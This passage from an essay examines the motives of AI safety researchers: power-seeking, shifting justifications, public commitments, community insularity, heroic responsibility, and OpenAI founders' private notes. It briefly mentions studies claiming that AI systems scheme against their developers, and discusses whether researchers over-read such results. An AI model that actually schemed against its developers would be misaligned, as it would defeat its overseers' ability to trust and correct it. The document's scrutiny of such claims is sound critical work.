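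In 2024, while working at OpenAI, Ngo described a more general version of the problem. He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that increase its power. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, and favours people who share its worries when hiring and making grants. He stressed that this didn't make its members selfish or their strategies wrong. But someone who wants to prevent a disaster and someone who just wants power would both do these things, so outsiders can't tell them apart. They often respond by ignoring the stated reasons and resisting whoever seems to be gaining power.

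### Reasons that arrive after the work

A researcher may start a project because it interests her and work out its theory of change a year later. That isn't wrong in itself, since scientists often discover an idea's use long after they have had it, and Ngo himself wants more research led by curiosity. A project becomes suspicious when the reasons given for it keep changing but the work doesn't. Ngo finds Anthropic hard to assess partly because its employees sometimes talk about alignment, sometimes about beating OpenAI and sometimes about beating China. A large company could honestly have all three reasons. But if one fails, its employees can fall back on the other two without reconsidering the work.

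Long chains of reasons are another warning sign. Ngo describes people who work directly on the hard parts of alignment, others whose work should lead to more of that research, and others who support those people. Someone might enlarge a model so that colleagues can study RLHF, hoping their results will lead to ways of supervising much stronger systems and so reduce the danger. If each of these three steps has a 60 per cent chance of working, the whole chain has about a 22 per cent chance, while the larger model is useful to the company straight away.

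A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum describes how a researcher's work can drift from its stated theory of change. She starts from the danger of superintelligent AI, concludes that alignment is the most important problem, and tries to align the models that exist today. She ends up testing and monitoring a commercial product. The work is useful, but the company would need somebody to do it anyway, and she may still describe it to a charitable funder as work on existential risk. The critic compares this to charities paying for safer self-driving cars because they fear what such cars could do one day, when improving the cars would put more of them on the road.

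The essay is an opinion piece and doesn't show how often this happens. Marks would also dispute that the two problems are so separate. His plan is to make each generation of AI safe enough to help researchers with the next, so testing today's product helps make later systems safe. If he is right, the same work could serve the company and reduce the long-term danger. A researcher's priorities would show only in work that served one goal but not the other, which might include fixing a flaw that no customer would notice.

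### Whether people stop when the reason does

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the American atomic bomb project at Los Alamos because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In late 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up, and he left. Nearly all of his colleagues stayed and kept working after Germany surrendered the following May.

Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project is strong evidence that the German threat was his reason for working on it. The others' decision to stay is much weaker evidence that the threat wasn't their reason. Some of them may have had another good reason, such as ending the war with Japan, either from the beginning or later on. They may also have been too busy, or too fond of the physics, to reconsider why they were working on the bomb.

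Suppose 100 people give the same reason for their work, but it motivates only 50 of them and the other 50 are there for the pay. When that reason no longer applies, 30 of the sincere people leave, along with 5 of those who came for the pay. Of the 35 who leave, 86 per cent were sincere, but so were 20 of the 65 who stay, or nearly a third. It would therefore be reasonable to trust that people who leave were sincere, but unfair to assume that everyone who stays was insincere.

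Ngo applies something like this test to Anthropic. He believes Amodei originally intended the company not to push capabilities forward, and he notes that no employee has publicly resigned over the change. But people can resign without saying why, and some may have joined for reasons that the change didn't affect. As counterevidence, a commenter noted that Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on RLHF and WebGPT, both left OpenAI for a small alignment theory organisation, which is an odd move for people who mainly want influence over important decisions. Ngo replied that a few years at an AI company may give people most of what they wanted from it, so their leaving is not very surprising.

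### Saying in advance what would change your mind

If nobody wrote down the reason for a decision, it is hard to tell whether that reason still holds. Ngo therefore wants people who make complicated decisions to state publicly the beliefs their choices depend on, and to say so if one of those beliefs turns out to be false or if they come to rely on different ones. He prefers individuals to do this in their own names, because when a group makes a statement, nobody in particular has to answer for it. Ngo argues that if Amodei had publicly explained his intention not to advance capabilities, employees and outsiders would have found it much easier to respond when Anthropic changed course.

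A declaration is useful only if it could later embarrass the person who made it. Ngo declares his belief that research is reliably valuable when people of high integrity do it and it aims at deep scientific understanding. Readers learn what he cares about, but it's hard to imagine an event that would show he had abandoned that belief. A safety researcher could commit herself more firmly by writing that she will leave if her company releases a model that has failed the company's own safety tests. She might still choose a condition she knows will never be met, or have to keep quiet about the test results if it is, but having written it down, she would find it harder to forget what she once thought unacceptable.

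Carlsmith published his reasons for joining Anthropic on 3 November 2025, after leaving his old job and before starting the new one in the middle of that month. He wrote down what he believed before the job could affect his views, but he couldn't know how it would affect him. Ngo made his admission about prestige years after joining OpenAI, and after he had left. He knows how the job turned out and what it did to his judgement, but he may remember his younger self in a way that suits his current argument.

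Carlsmith had already accepted the offer when he wrote the essay, so he wasn't writing from a neutral position. He says he showed it to the communications staff of both employers before publication, though he was speaking only for himself. He also already held shares in public companies whose value tends to rise and fall with AI, and he says he will try to stay comfortable with the possibility that these shares and his stake in Anthropic will lose value.

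Readers can compare his essay with what he says later. If in a few years he is no more worried about misalignment than his typical colleague, and finds the company's position on regulation about right, he may have learned something, or the job may have changed him. Readers won't be able to tell which from the essay, but they will know that his views changed and can ask what evidence changed them.

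Marks checks his own motives by asking whether he would be happy for every AI developer to read his research. If he would, he is probably not doing it mainly to help Anthropic win. He says he has published less recently and that this may be a bad sign. Some of the unpublished work is too dull to write up, some involves company secrets, and some would make models more commercially valuable, so he would have to argue with colleagues about releasing it. The check is useful because he can fail it and he says so when the result is awkward.

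Ngo's advice applies to a decision of his own. Before Resolution offered him a research job in 2026, he had written a document about the danger of automating alignment research, which was part of Resolution's plan, and had shared it during the interviews. He accepted the job without pressing the point. After Resolution withdrew the offer, he wrote that he couldn't in good conscience recommend working there, partly because of this danger. He had raised the worry while he still wanted the job, so it didn't start as resentment over losing the offer. But the worry hadn't stopped him from accepting, and he now calls it a significant mistake to have said yes without thinking harder about how joining might do harm.

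## How identity and community affect changing one's mind

Ngo wants people to state publicly what their choices depend on, so that others can see when a reason has failed. But someone who announces a commitment may feel that she has already become the kind of person she said she would be, and so put less effort into becoming one. She may also find it harder to give up a belief once her friends and colleagues know her by it.

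### Announcing an intention

In *When Intentions Go Public*, Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues (2009) argue that telling others about a plan can make people less likely to carry it out when the plan is a step towards an identity, such as being a scientist. People usually assume the opposite, because someone who has announced a plan wants to seem consistent or expects to have to explain themselves. But an aspiring scientist can feel more like one by describing herself as one or owning the right equipment, as well as by doing the work. If her colleagues hear that she intends to write a paper, that may give her some of the same feeling, and she then has less need to write it.

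In their first experiment, 49 psychology students in Germany wrote down two things they intended to do for their studies over the next week. The experimenter read some students' intentions, and told the others that the page was in the questionnaire by mistake and would be thrown away. A week later, the students whose intentions had gone unread said they had followed through on an average of 2.7 days, compared with 1.9 days for those whose intentions had been read.

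Those figures relied on the students' own reports, so the researchers next timed students as they worked. Law students who had said they meant to make the best use of educational opportunities spent 41.5 minutes on practice cases if the experimenter had looked at that statement and 45.7 minutes if she hadn't. In a third experiment, aspiring clinical psychologists watched a therapy video for about five minutes less if the experimenter had noticed their intention to study such videos. Being noticed made no difference to students heading into other branches of psychology. The gap was largest, at 11 minutes, among the students most committed to becoming clinical psychologists.

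The last experiment tested the explanation. Some law students told a small group what they intended to do for their careers, while others rated pictures of landscapes. Those who had told the group then said they felt more like jurists. However, they had also just been talking about law, which could have had the same effect even if no one had listened.

These experiments were small, with 168 people in all. The 11-minute gap came from only 13 of them and is almost three standard deviations, so large for a study of this kind that it is probably an overestimate. In *Does disclosing intention make it less likely that we act on it?*, Glessmer (2025) looked for follow-up research and found no clear answer. She mentions no direct replication, but found related studies of people who think of themselves as green. These people generally had stronger intentions to help the environment. The link disappeared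 among those who had already done a lot and had majority support for their values, as the theory predicts. In another study, an app that tracked people's carbon footprints cut their emissions by 23 per cent on average, but had less effect on people with a strong green identity. The researchers' simpler explanation was that those people already knew most of what the app told them.

*Symbolic Moral Self-Completion* concludes that people strive less to be moral after others have recognised them for helping. If so, someone who is welcomed warmly on a forum for announcing a move into AI safety might work a little less hard at it afterwards.

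People on a rationalist forum voiced a similar suspicion in the discussion, in about 2009, that produced the proposal to screen out status seekers. One participant said that far more people talked about existential risks, often very excitedly, than did anything about them. Others guessed that most people interested in the subject wanted to seem both caring and hard-headed, partly to themselves. These are only impressions, and someone who just talks about AI risk may never have meant to do more.

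The experiments don't show that every public commitment backfires, because the students' intentions were mostly vague and nobody was going to check on them. Gollwitzer and colleagues suggest, as a question for future research, that people might be more likely to act on an intention they have made public if it set a specific standard that others could check, or came with a plan for when to act. A researcher's promise to leave her company if it releases a model that has failed the company's own safety tests sets such a standard and specifies when she will act. A statement that she is always open to changing her mind is too vague to do either, and in a community that admires open-mindedness, it may also earn her a reputation for it before she has given up any belief.

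### When giving up a belief would cost friends

Psychologists say people are protecting their identity when they resist evidence because accepting it would set them apart from their group. They can do this without being dishonest. For most people, a mistaken opinion about a large public question has almost no effect on the outcome, but disagreeing with their friends about it can make their lives noticeably worse. An AI risk researcher has more reason to get the answer right, because she will use it to decide what to work on. She also has more to lose by changing her mind, because her job may depend on the belief, as may her friendships.

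A common piece of advice is therefore to make as few beliefs as possible part of one's identity. Some effective altruists try to follow it by describing their movement as a question, how to do the most good, instead of a set of answers. This should make it easier to drop a particular cause. But it would help less for someone whose job, grant and friends all come from that cause, because she would lose just as much by leaving, no matter what she called herself.

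Experimenters usually look for identity protection by showing the same evidence to people with opposite loyalties and seeing whether they judge it differently. But people with no loyalties would also judge it differently if they started with different beliefs. Suppose two readers with no loyalties see a study which concludes that AI systems scheme against their developers. Both think that half of such studies are good, that a good study reaches the right conclusion 90 per cent of the time, and that a bad one does so 50 per cent of the time. One reader was already 90 per cent sure that the systems scheme, and the other was only 10 per cent sure. After seeing the study, the first reader should think there is a 62 per cent chance that it is good, while the second should think there is a 26 per cent chance.

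A better experiment would change what people stand to lose and keep the evidence the same. For example, experimenters could randomly assign researchers to judge a study either anonymously or in front of their colleagues. If the researchers sided with their group only when colleagues were watching, that would suggest they were hiding their doubts rather than resisting the evidence.

A group can fail to change its mind because members hide their doubts. Suppose 30 of the 100 people at an organisation doubt its main plan, but only 5 say so. Their colleagues may conclude that the other 95 support the plan, which gives the 25 silent doubters more reason to keep quiet.

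### How opinions spread through the field

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the AI safety community develops and sustains itself. They examined four ways it forms and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one community, whose ways of recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

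They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a campus group to find like-minded people, and there she reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. Discussions in these circles lead her to choose a career in reducing the risk. She takes a job building language models and reads safety research on the community's forums in her spare time. By then, her companions, her career and much of her evidence about AI have come from the same community. If she began to doubt that evidence, she would naturally ask the people who had given it to her.

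Ahmed and colleagues show how belief and belonging could become hard to separate, but they didn't try to measure how often members change their minds. They note that the community was still thriving after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange associated with one of its large funders, so its beliefs evidently didn't depend on that money.

Some insiders think the community has become too closed. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked them, among other things, what mistakes the community had made. Eight called it too insular, for reasons including its dismissal of people who study AI's present harms, its neglect of the social sciences and its off-putting jargon. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, criticised the secrecy that Ngo praised as restraint. She thought some researchers, such as those at MIRI, had shared too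 little about their results, and argued that secret work probably isn't very good, partly because people with other perspectives have had little chance to criticise it.

Four interviewees thought members did too little independent thinking. Alex Turner was concerned about "hero worship" of a few leading thinkers, and Ole Jorgensen suspected that many people defer to others without realising it. Such deference makes agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each of five researchers has a 70 per cent chance of judging it correctly. If all five reach the same verdict independently, they are almost 99 per cent likely to be right. If four of them have copied the fifth, the chance is still 70 per cent. If the four sincerely believe they worked it out for themselves, asking them won't reveal the copying.

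McLean counted only the people who happened to raise a criticism, so the other 13 may also have thought that members were too deferential. The interviews also revealed more opposition to the field's standard views than McLean expected. The sample probably exaggerates this opposition, since McLean chose people partly for their range of opinion, but the finding suggests that members can disagree about a lot without having to leave.

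People in the field have also changed their minds about some things. Three interviewees said the field had long underestimated what public support and government policy could do, yet by then many people were working on policy. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's early theoretical research because there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time, but he thought the best work was now all empirical. People changed their views here because the evidence changed, but doing so was fairly easy because they could switch from theory to experiments and keep their reasons for being in the field.

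A finding that made the danger from AI look smaller would be a harder test of researchers' willingness to change their minds. A paper quoted in Transformer compares research on scheming by AI systems with research about 50 years ago on whether apes could learn language. It accepts that most safety researchers are motivated by genuine concern, but says this concern could lead them to read too much into signs of rogue behaviour. It also says that a small, close-knit group wrote most of the papers on scheming and had long argued that very powerful AI might arrive soon. This is an argument from analogy, and it doesn't show that any particular result is wrong.

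Employers can create the opposite pressure. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. A researcher there might feel pressure from her friends to find danger and from her managers to play it down. These pressures wouldn't necessarily cancel out, because she could satisfy both by talking freely about danger in private and publishing very little about it.

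### What researchers have measured

Most measurements of insularity concern who works with whom. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords to sort papers and authors into AI safety, AI ethics or a mixture. Among authors with at least two papers, 83 per cent of co-author links joined people in the same category. Five per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two fields, so safety and ethics researchers could have much less contact if a few people left.

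But people often co-author papers with people who share their skills, and that doesn't mean they would ignore evidence from others. About half of the researchers with at least two papers had a mixed record, which makes the divide look less severe. Roytburg and Miller also left out work that hadn't appeared at a conference, including the forum posts in which many AI risk researchers publish.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* includes a small pilot study of whether outsiders check the field's claims. Of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. These results suggest that researchers are willing to say they might be wrong but rarely cite outsiders who have tried to prove them wrong. However, one person judged all ten papers, and the sample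 is too small to give a reliable rate for the field.

The paper proposes eight principles for safety research. One would require at least one independent and hostile replication of any major safety claim. Another would have critics' reports appear alongside the original paper, with rewards for people who find flaws. Rules like these could help because they don't depend on the author overcoming her loyalties; they give other people a reason to doubt her and a way to gain standing in the community by doing it well. The benefit would be smaller if the critics all came from the same circle, since they might share the assumption that most needed testing.

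None of this work measured whether belonging to the community makes people slower to change their minds, or whether announcing a career in AI safety makes them put in less effort. Both effects are inferred from studies of students and green consumers, from interviews, and from what individuals have noticed in themselves.

### What a close community makes possible

Closeness also has advantages. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a new research team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger from the internet. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. People who trust each other can share a result and get comments the same day. LessWrong, the rationalist forum where many alignment researchers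 publish, hosts long, detailed discussions that traditional journals rarely offer.

Some of those discussions do change people's minds, as when Ngo withdrew his criticism of Amodei. It may be easier to concede a point to people who will still count you as one of them.

A community can also keep an unpopular idea alive. Until recently, most academics dismissed alignment research as a fringe interest. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability, compared their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. A researcher working alone might well have given up or kept quiet, but one with like-minded colleagues could carry on until the subject became respectable, much as a few geologists kept working on continental drift. Loyalty would have protected a mistaken idea just as well, though, so it helps only if the group eventually finds out whether its idea is right.

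The same trust can make this harder to find out. To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, researchers have to gain "significant trust" from existing members. This probably keeps the discussion good, but critics must win over the people they want to criticise. David Krueger, an AI professor, reported in 2023 that he had asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual academic venues. A common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

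### Life around Constellation

Constellation is a shared office in Berkeley where people from many of the main AI safety organisations work. A resident who spent the summer of 2026 there said it is easy in the Bay Area to work, live and eat lunch with AI safety people, go to an AI safety event in the evening, and spend the weekend with friends from the field. The resident enjoyed much of this and thought it made an unusual career less lonely, but also that some people found it harder to switch off from work.

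One of the resident's colleagues had picked up so many gestures and speech patterns from people in the field that someone else could tell who had influenced him. The resident thought the summer had also changed which career choices seemed reasonable, and probably other things harder to notice. People everywhere imitate their colleagues, so this doesn't show that anyone had adopted a false belief. But someone who can copy a tone of voice without noticing might pick up an estimate of when AI will become dangerous in the same way.

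Money and personal relationships add to these ties. Transformer reports that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. METR, which tests AI models, has hired former Coefficient Giving staff. The same article says that nearly every AI safety researcher in the Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or lovers who work in the same office or at a leading AI company. Someone who lost faith in a research programme might therefore have to disappoint a donor, a housemate and a partner.

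People outside the field could act as a check, especially those who knew a researcher before she joined. The resident at Constellation pointed out that their opinions of the cause can usefully differ from their opinions of the people and organisations working on it. A mother might accept that AI is dangerous and still think her son was foolish to drop out of university. A former colleague might respect the cause but find the organisations amateurish. An old friend might take the work seriously and notice that the researcher has become harder to talk to.

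Outsiders are more reliable on some of these questions than on others. An old friend can see a change in someone's manner that newer friends would miss, but may not know whether a safety method works. People who join in mid-career are better placed to judge the field's management, because they have worked in good law firms, newsrooms or security teams. They may lose some of this perspective as they settle in, so it makes sense to ask them early.

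In August 2026, the resident was recruiting people to interview AI safety workers about how the field had affected their relationships, and planned to speak to relatives, partners and old friends directly where possible. If the first ten interviews suggested that most relationships were fine, the resident would worry less. Interviews like these can uncover changes the workers hadn't noticed but can't show whether the community caused them, because people who move to Berkeley to work on AI risk may already have been changing.

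A residency with more good applicants than places could test this. It could ask all of them how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and which research they consider most useful, then choose among the equally qualified ones by lot and ask everyone again a year later. If those who got places moved closer to the prevailing views at Constellation than those who missed out, the residency would have caused the difference. To find out whether it also made them slower to change their minds, the organisers could then check that both groups had started out about equally confident and show them the same new evidence against those views.

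## The sense of a historical mission

Besides belonging to a community, a researcher may see herself as one of the few people who will decide how history turns out. This sense of historical mission is easy to mistake for concern about the outcome, because both make her work hard and take the danger seriously.

### Whether it matters who solves the problem

Suppose a researcher is trying to make advanced AI safe, and another group announces that it has found a way to do so without needing her work. Its solution is as good as hers would have been and comes just as soon. If she cares only about the outcome, she should be as content as if she had solved the problem herself. If she has a sense of mission, she will be relieved but will also feel that she has missed her life's purpose.

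A curious researcher might be disappointed too, but another good puzzle would console her. Someone who wanted status might be satisfied if everyone mistakenly gave her the credit. Neither would much comfort someone with a sense of mission, who wanted to have made the difference herself.

The other group's solution has to be as good as hers, because a researcher who distrusts a rival's methods may want to do the work herself purely out of concern. As in hiring, her behaviour is a better guide to her motives than her own account. For example, she might send her data to a group that really is ahead, or advise her funders to support it.

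### Yudkowsky on responsibility

Much of the field's language for personal responsibility comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who put some of it into an online novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. LessWrong's *Heroic responsibility* defines the term as a responsibility to get the job done whatever happens, without passing any of it to someone else. In the novel, Harry tells Hermione that reporting bullies to a teacher doesn't end her responsibility to protect other girls from them. If the teacher fails, Harry thinks it is still Hermione's fault, even if she followed the rules or tried her best.

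Taken literally, this doesn't require Hermione to stop the bullies herself, because it's enough if the teacher does. But she must never count on the teacher, and someone who thinks about AI this way could easily conclude that everything depends on them. The idea has lasted, and LessWrong lists discussions of it from 2012 to 2025.

In *Something to Protect*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that people learn to think clearly when something matters more to them than their pride in being rational. He asks readers to choose between saving 400 people for certain and a 90 per cent chance of saving 500. Many people choose certainty and feel virtuous about it. But if your daughter is one of the 500 and you don't know which, her chance of survival is 80 per cent with the first option and 90 per cent with the second. Yudkowsky thinks people get desperate enough to do the arithmetic only when more than their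 own life is at stake. He says he went beyond what his teachers had taught him only once he had something terribly important to do.

He also warns readers against picking a cause because they feel they need one. Some readers found this frustrating. One had nothing desperately important to protect and asked if that meant they were doomed. Another had been returning to the essay for about seven years without finding anything to protect.

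MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Thing That I Protect*, passes on a summary of a later essay in which Yudkowsky says he is working for a much better future, not for friendly AI as such. If his goal is that outcome rather than a role for himself, he should be content for someone else to bring it about. He also saw a danger in his sense of duty. In an early essay on his plans for friendly AI, he warned, "Beware lest Friendliness eat your soul," and wrote that he was still answerable for the consequences of what his ethics required him to do.

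### One chance in ten thousand

A forum commenter describes a calculation that could persuade someone to accept an unhappy career in alignment research. Thousands of people are working on the problem, so her chance of making the critical contribution is at most about 1 in 10,000. But if all goes well, she might live for a million much happier years. The commenter concludes that this chance is worth being quite unhappy now, but doubts that most people spell out the reasoning.

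A 1 in 10,000 chance of a million years is worth 100 years on average. If she gives up the happiness of a 40-year career, the expected gain is larger than the loss, even before counting the extra happiness in each future year. So a small chance of success isn't enough reason to quit, but the result depends heavily on assumptions she can't check.

| Assumption | Expected gain, to set against 40 unhappy years |
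|---|---|
| The commenter's figures | 100 years |
| Nine times out of ten, someone else would have made the contribution in time | 10 years |
| She also has a 0.8 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would not otherwise happen | 20 years |
| Her real chance is 1 in a million | 1 year |

It is easy to overestimate the odds of a long shot. *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process* describes people who talk themselves into a bet because even a 1 per cent chance would justify it, when the real chance is more like 0.0001 per cent. It is just as easy to overlook the possible harm. *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* points out that in real life "swinging for the fences" can leave someone's impact far below zero. For instance, a foundation that gambles its whole endowment could strand people who have built careers on its support.

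If about 1,100 people work on AI risk and only one of them will make the critical contribution, their chances can't average more than 1 in 1,100. An exceptional researcher could reasonably think her own chance was 1 in 100, but if all 1,100 thought so, their estimates would add up to 11 critical contributions.

The commenter's figures don't show that she has to be unhappy, either. Suppose she could do another safety job she enjoys, with a 0.9 in 10,000 chance of success. She would expect 90 future years instead of 100 but keep the 40 happy ones. The figures also give her no reason to want to be the one who succeeds, since she would live just as long if a colleague did.

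Readers of *Something to Protect* argued about how far such reasoning should go. One said he would give up saving four people for certain for a 0.00000009 per cent chance of saving five billion, which would save 4.5 lives on average. Another joked that the rulers of our simulated universe had demanded, among other things, a $100 donation to Yudkowsky's institute. If the imagined payoff is large enough, such reasoning can justify almost anything. A chance of 1 in 10,000 is far less absurd, and engineers routinely take such chances seriously, but they usually have failure records to estimate them from.

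### Working hard and standing alone

A sense of mission could make people work harder because someone who feels personally responsible for a problem will start on it without waiting for others. People who are merely concerned might leave it to someone else, and if everybody did that, nobody would work on it.

A sense of historical mission could also help someone working on AI risk hold an unpopular opinion. Yudkowsky thinks that being the only dissenter in a crowd frightens people more than a risk to their lives, and he cites teenagers who drink at parties and then drive home. When a reader worried about what others would think if a rational gamble failed, Yudkowsky replied that this worry would not slow down someone whose cause mattered far more than other people's opinions. He was drawing on his own experience, not a study.

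One critic objected that if people value a cause more than rationality, they will drop rationality whenever it threatens the cause. A defender answered that a person with something to protect has more reason to be accurate, because her mistakes could harm it. This is a good answer when she can find out about her mistakes. But Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he would probably not learn for at least another ten years whether he had finally succeeded or failed. Thirteen years later, a reader asked what the feedback had been, and another eventually replied that it was not good. During a wait that long, a sense of mission would help someone ignore critics whether or not they were right.

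### The tragic hero

A short forum note describes people its author knows who agree about whether international coordination is possible but do opposite kinds of work. Among those who think it is hopeless, some build powerful AI so that worse people won't get there first, while others work on safety because somebody has to solve the technical problem. Among those who think it is possible, some want to build powerful AI before governments ban it, while others work on regulation.

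Readers suggested several possible motives for choosing capabilities research. One thought it was mostly status and power, because anyone who only wanted hard problems would do mathematics. Another called it "glory", meaning the chance to build a new kind of intelligence with brilliant colleagues and become rich and famous for it. The note's author replied that the work is fun, and that they had done it without pay or publishing anything long before AI was a big deal.

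A third reader thought people were looking for meaning. Someone who races to build AI safely and dies because the universe is unfair can see himself as a tragic hero, but a policy advocate whose proposal never had a chance will find much less meaning in failure.

If this reader is right, a sense of mission would draw people towards building AI, even when policy work would reduce the risk more. It would also make them care less whether their plan is likely to work, because a heroic failure would still give them some of what they wanted. This is only a guess about other people's feelings, and the author's love of the work shows that it doesn't fit everyone.

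### Why well-meaning people overlook harm

People who want to make a difference may also prefer large actions to modest ones. Suppose a researcher can either repeat an important safety test, which will certainly do 3 units of good, or start a company, which has a 10 per cent chance of doing 50 units of good and a 90 per cent chance of doing 4 units of harm. The company does 1.4 units of good on average, so she should repeat the test. But if she leaves out the possible harm, the company appears to be worth 5 units, and she will choose it.

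Dai's *Managing risks while trying to do good* explains why even sincere altruists might leave out the risk that their project will cause serious harm. People get status for trying to do good long before anyone knows the results. This is hard to avoid, because they need encouragement and influence to do the work at all. But almost everyone cares about status, so altruists also want to look as though they are doing good. Admitting that a project could cause serious harm often means admitting that it does less good on average than it appears to, so they have a reason to hide the risk from other people, and perhaps from themselves.

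Dai's argument applies even to honest people whose altruism is sincere. A sense of mission could make the problem worse, because a researcher who sees the project as her part in history would lose more than her reputation by admitting that it might do harm. Dai offers no measurements and leaves readers to supply their own examples.

A comment on the essay describes another way good intentions can do harm. Twenty people think of publishing a dangerous idea and decide against it, and then one more person misjudges it and publishes. If each of the 21 has an independent 5 per cent chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95²¹, or about 66 per cent. Someone who believes in heroic responsibility may be especially likely to publish, because she has learned not to treat other people's judgement as an excuse for doing nothing.

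Dai suggests that altruists regularly ask themselves and others which risks they are overlooking, and that organisations give someone the job of managing risk. The risks he lists for his own writing include spreading bad ideas, having readers take good ideas too far, and speeding up AI capabilities. He also worries that he might slow progress by being the first to raise an idea and then pursuing it less vigorously than someone else would have, and he has no remedy for this risk.

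He would also like people to reward colleagues who take risks seriously and to notice those who avoid questions about them. But he warns that this could encourage people to appear more cautious than they are. He wrote down an example of someone avoiding such a question but deleted it, partly to protect his relationship with that person. One reader added that people who ask for public criticism of their own projects often regret it, because so few people do this that their projects look unusually risky instead of unusually well tested.

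### Trusting oneself with power

Someone who believes that everything depends on her may conclude that she needs power. One forum participant argues that heroic responsibility, or something like it, helped produce the race between AI companies, whose leaders each think or say that they are saving the world. On this view, the same idea would have justified Sam Altman in fighting OpenAI's board when it tried to dismiss him, if he believed the board was interfering with his mission. The participant would rather rely on boards, informed consent and the separation of powers, which limit the damage when someone's judgement is bad.

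Another participant replied that any founder might fight to keep his job, and that Yudkowsky's idea doesn't permit breaking moral rules or reasoning badly to win. A third doubted that boards and similar checks make much difference in this case. *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* points out that people on opposite sides, such as campaigners for new housing and neighbours who will do anything to stop it, can show the same quality. An appeal to responsibility therefore doesn't establish which side deserves the power.

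Leaders who trust only themselves can't all be right. Suppose each of four company heads thinks he has a 90 per cent chance of using great power well, and that each of the others has a 50 per cent chance. If their estimates of each other are correct, each has only a 50 per cent chance, and all four overestimate themselves.

One of the forum participants thinks observers can tell responsibility from a wish for power by watching someone over time. A responsible person stays with the same problem for years, turns down prestigious opportunities that don't help with it, and sometimes gives up power for ethical reasons, while someone who wants power moves to whatever issue is fashionable and works with whoever has influence. The participant also thinks that narrow powers are less corrupting than general ones. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be a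 false alarm, could affect the fate of the world, but he couldn't have used his position to buy a company. A person with a billion dollars can do almost anything, which gives many more people a reason to flatter or manipulate them.

Founders may also have less control than they imagine. If the head of an AI company came to believe that the company was bad for the world, he couldn't just shut it down. He would have to spend years redirecting it, or leave and be replaced.

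### Amodei's warning about prophets

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, criticised this kind of self-image in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay about the benefits of AI. He objects to company leaders and well-known people in AI risk who talk about the future "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thinks it is dangerous to see companies as shaping the world by themselves, or to treat practical technical goals as religious ones.

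Amodei's own position makes the warning hard to follow. In the same essay, he writes that AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty, and that people need an inspiring vision as well as fear. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that humanity would soon have "almost unimaginable power". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described this second essay as an attempt to jar people into a public debate, and noted that Anthropic's latest products were widely discussed in Silicon Valley. Amodei was therefore warning the public about a technology his company was helping to build and sell.

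He answers the charge of gloom by saying that the risks are all that stands between humanity and a very good future. He says Anthropic talks about the risks so much because people's actions can greatly change them, whereas market forces will bring most of the benefits anyway. This is a sensible reason for working on safety. But if the benefits are coming anyway, he can't use them to justify Anthropic's part in building AI. He has to argue that its presence makes the technology safer, which gives the company an important role in how AI turns out.

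Some critics think Amodei, too, sounds like a prophet. *Machina Deus* sees a deep longing for something like a god beneath the essay's numbers and footnotes. A Social Science Research Council page compares stories about an AI apocalypse with religious ones, in which a time of suffering leads to a final crisis, a rescue and a utopia. The resemblance may help explain why the story appeals to people, and why some of them want to be the rescuer. It doesn't make the forecasts false, since a real danger that people narrowly escaped would fit the same pattern.

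### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

Founders usually describe their motives for an audience, in interviews and essays. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public notes that its founders had not meant to publish. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was an early donor, sued in 2024 over its change from a charity into a business. He told the court "It's not OK to steal a charity" at the trial in 2026, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026).

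The most awkward document for OpenAI was the journal of its president, Greg Brockman. In September 2017, while the founders were arguing with Musk about control, Brockman called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he wrote the question days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge quoted his notes in the order that sent the case to trial.

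By May 2026 Brockman's stake was worth almost $30 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer asked why he hadn't given most of it to OpenAI's charitable foundation. WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reports that he defended the stake as the product of "blood, sweat, and tears".

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) replies that Musk chose misleading extracts, and it prints longer ones. In November 2017 Brockman wrote that he couldn't tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because that would be a lie if they started a for-profit company three months later. OpenAI says that this was a reason to refuse Musk's terms, that it did refuse them, and that nobody lied to him. Brockman also wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk. He hoped to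 raise enough money to have "shown him that we can outperform him even at something he's great at".

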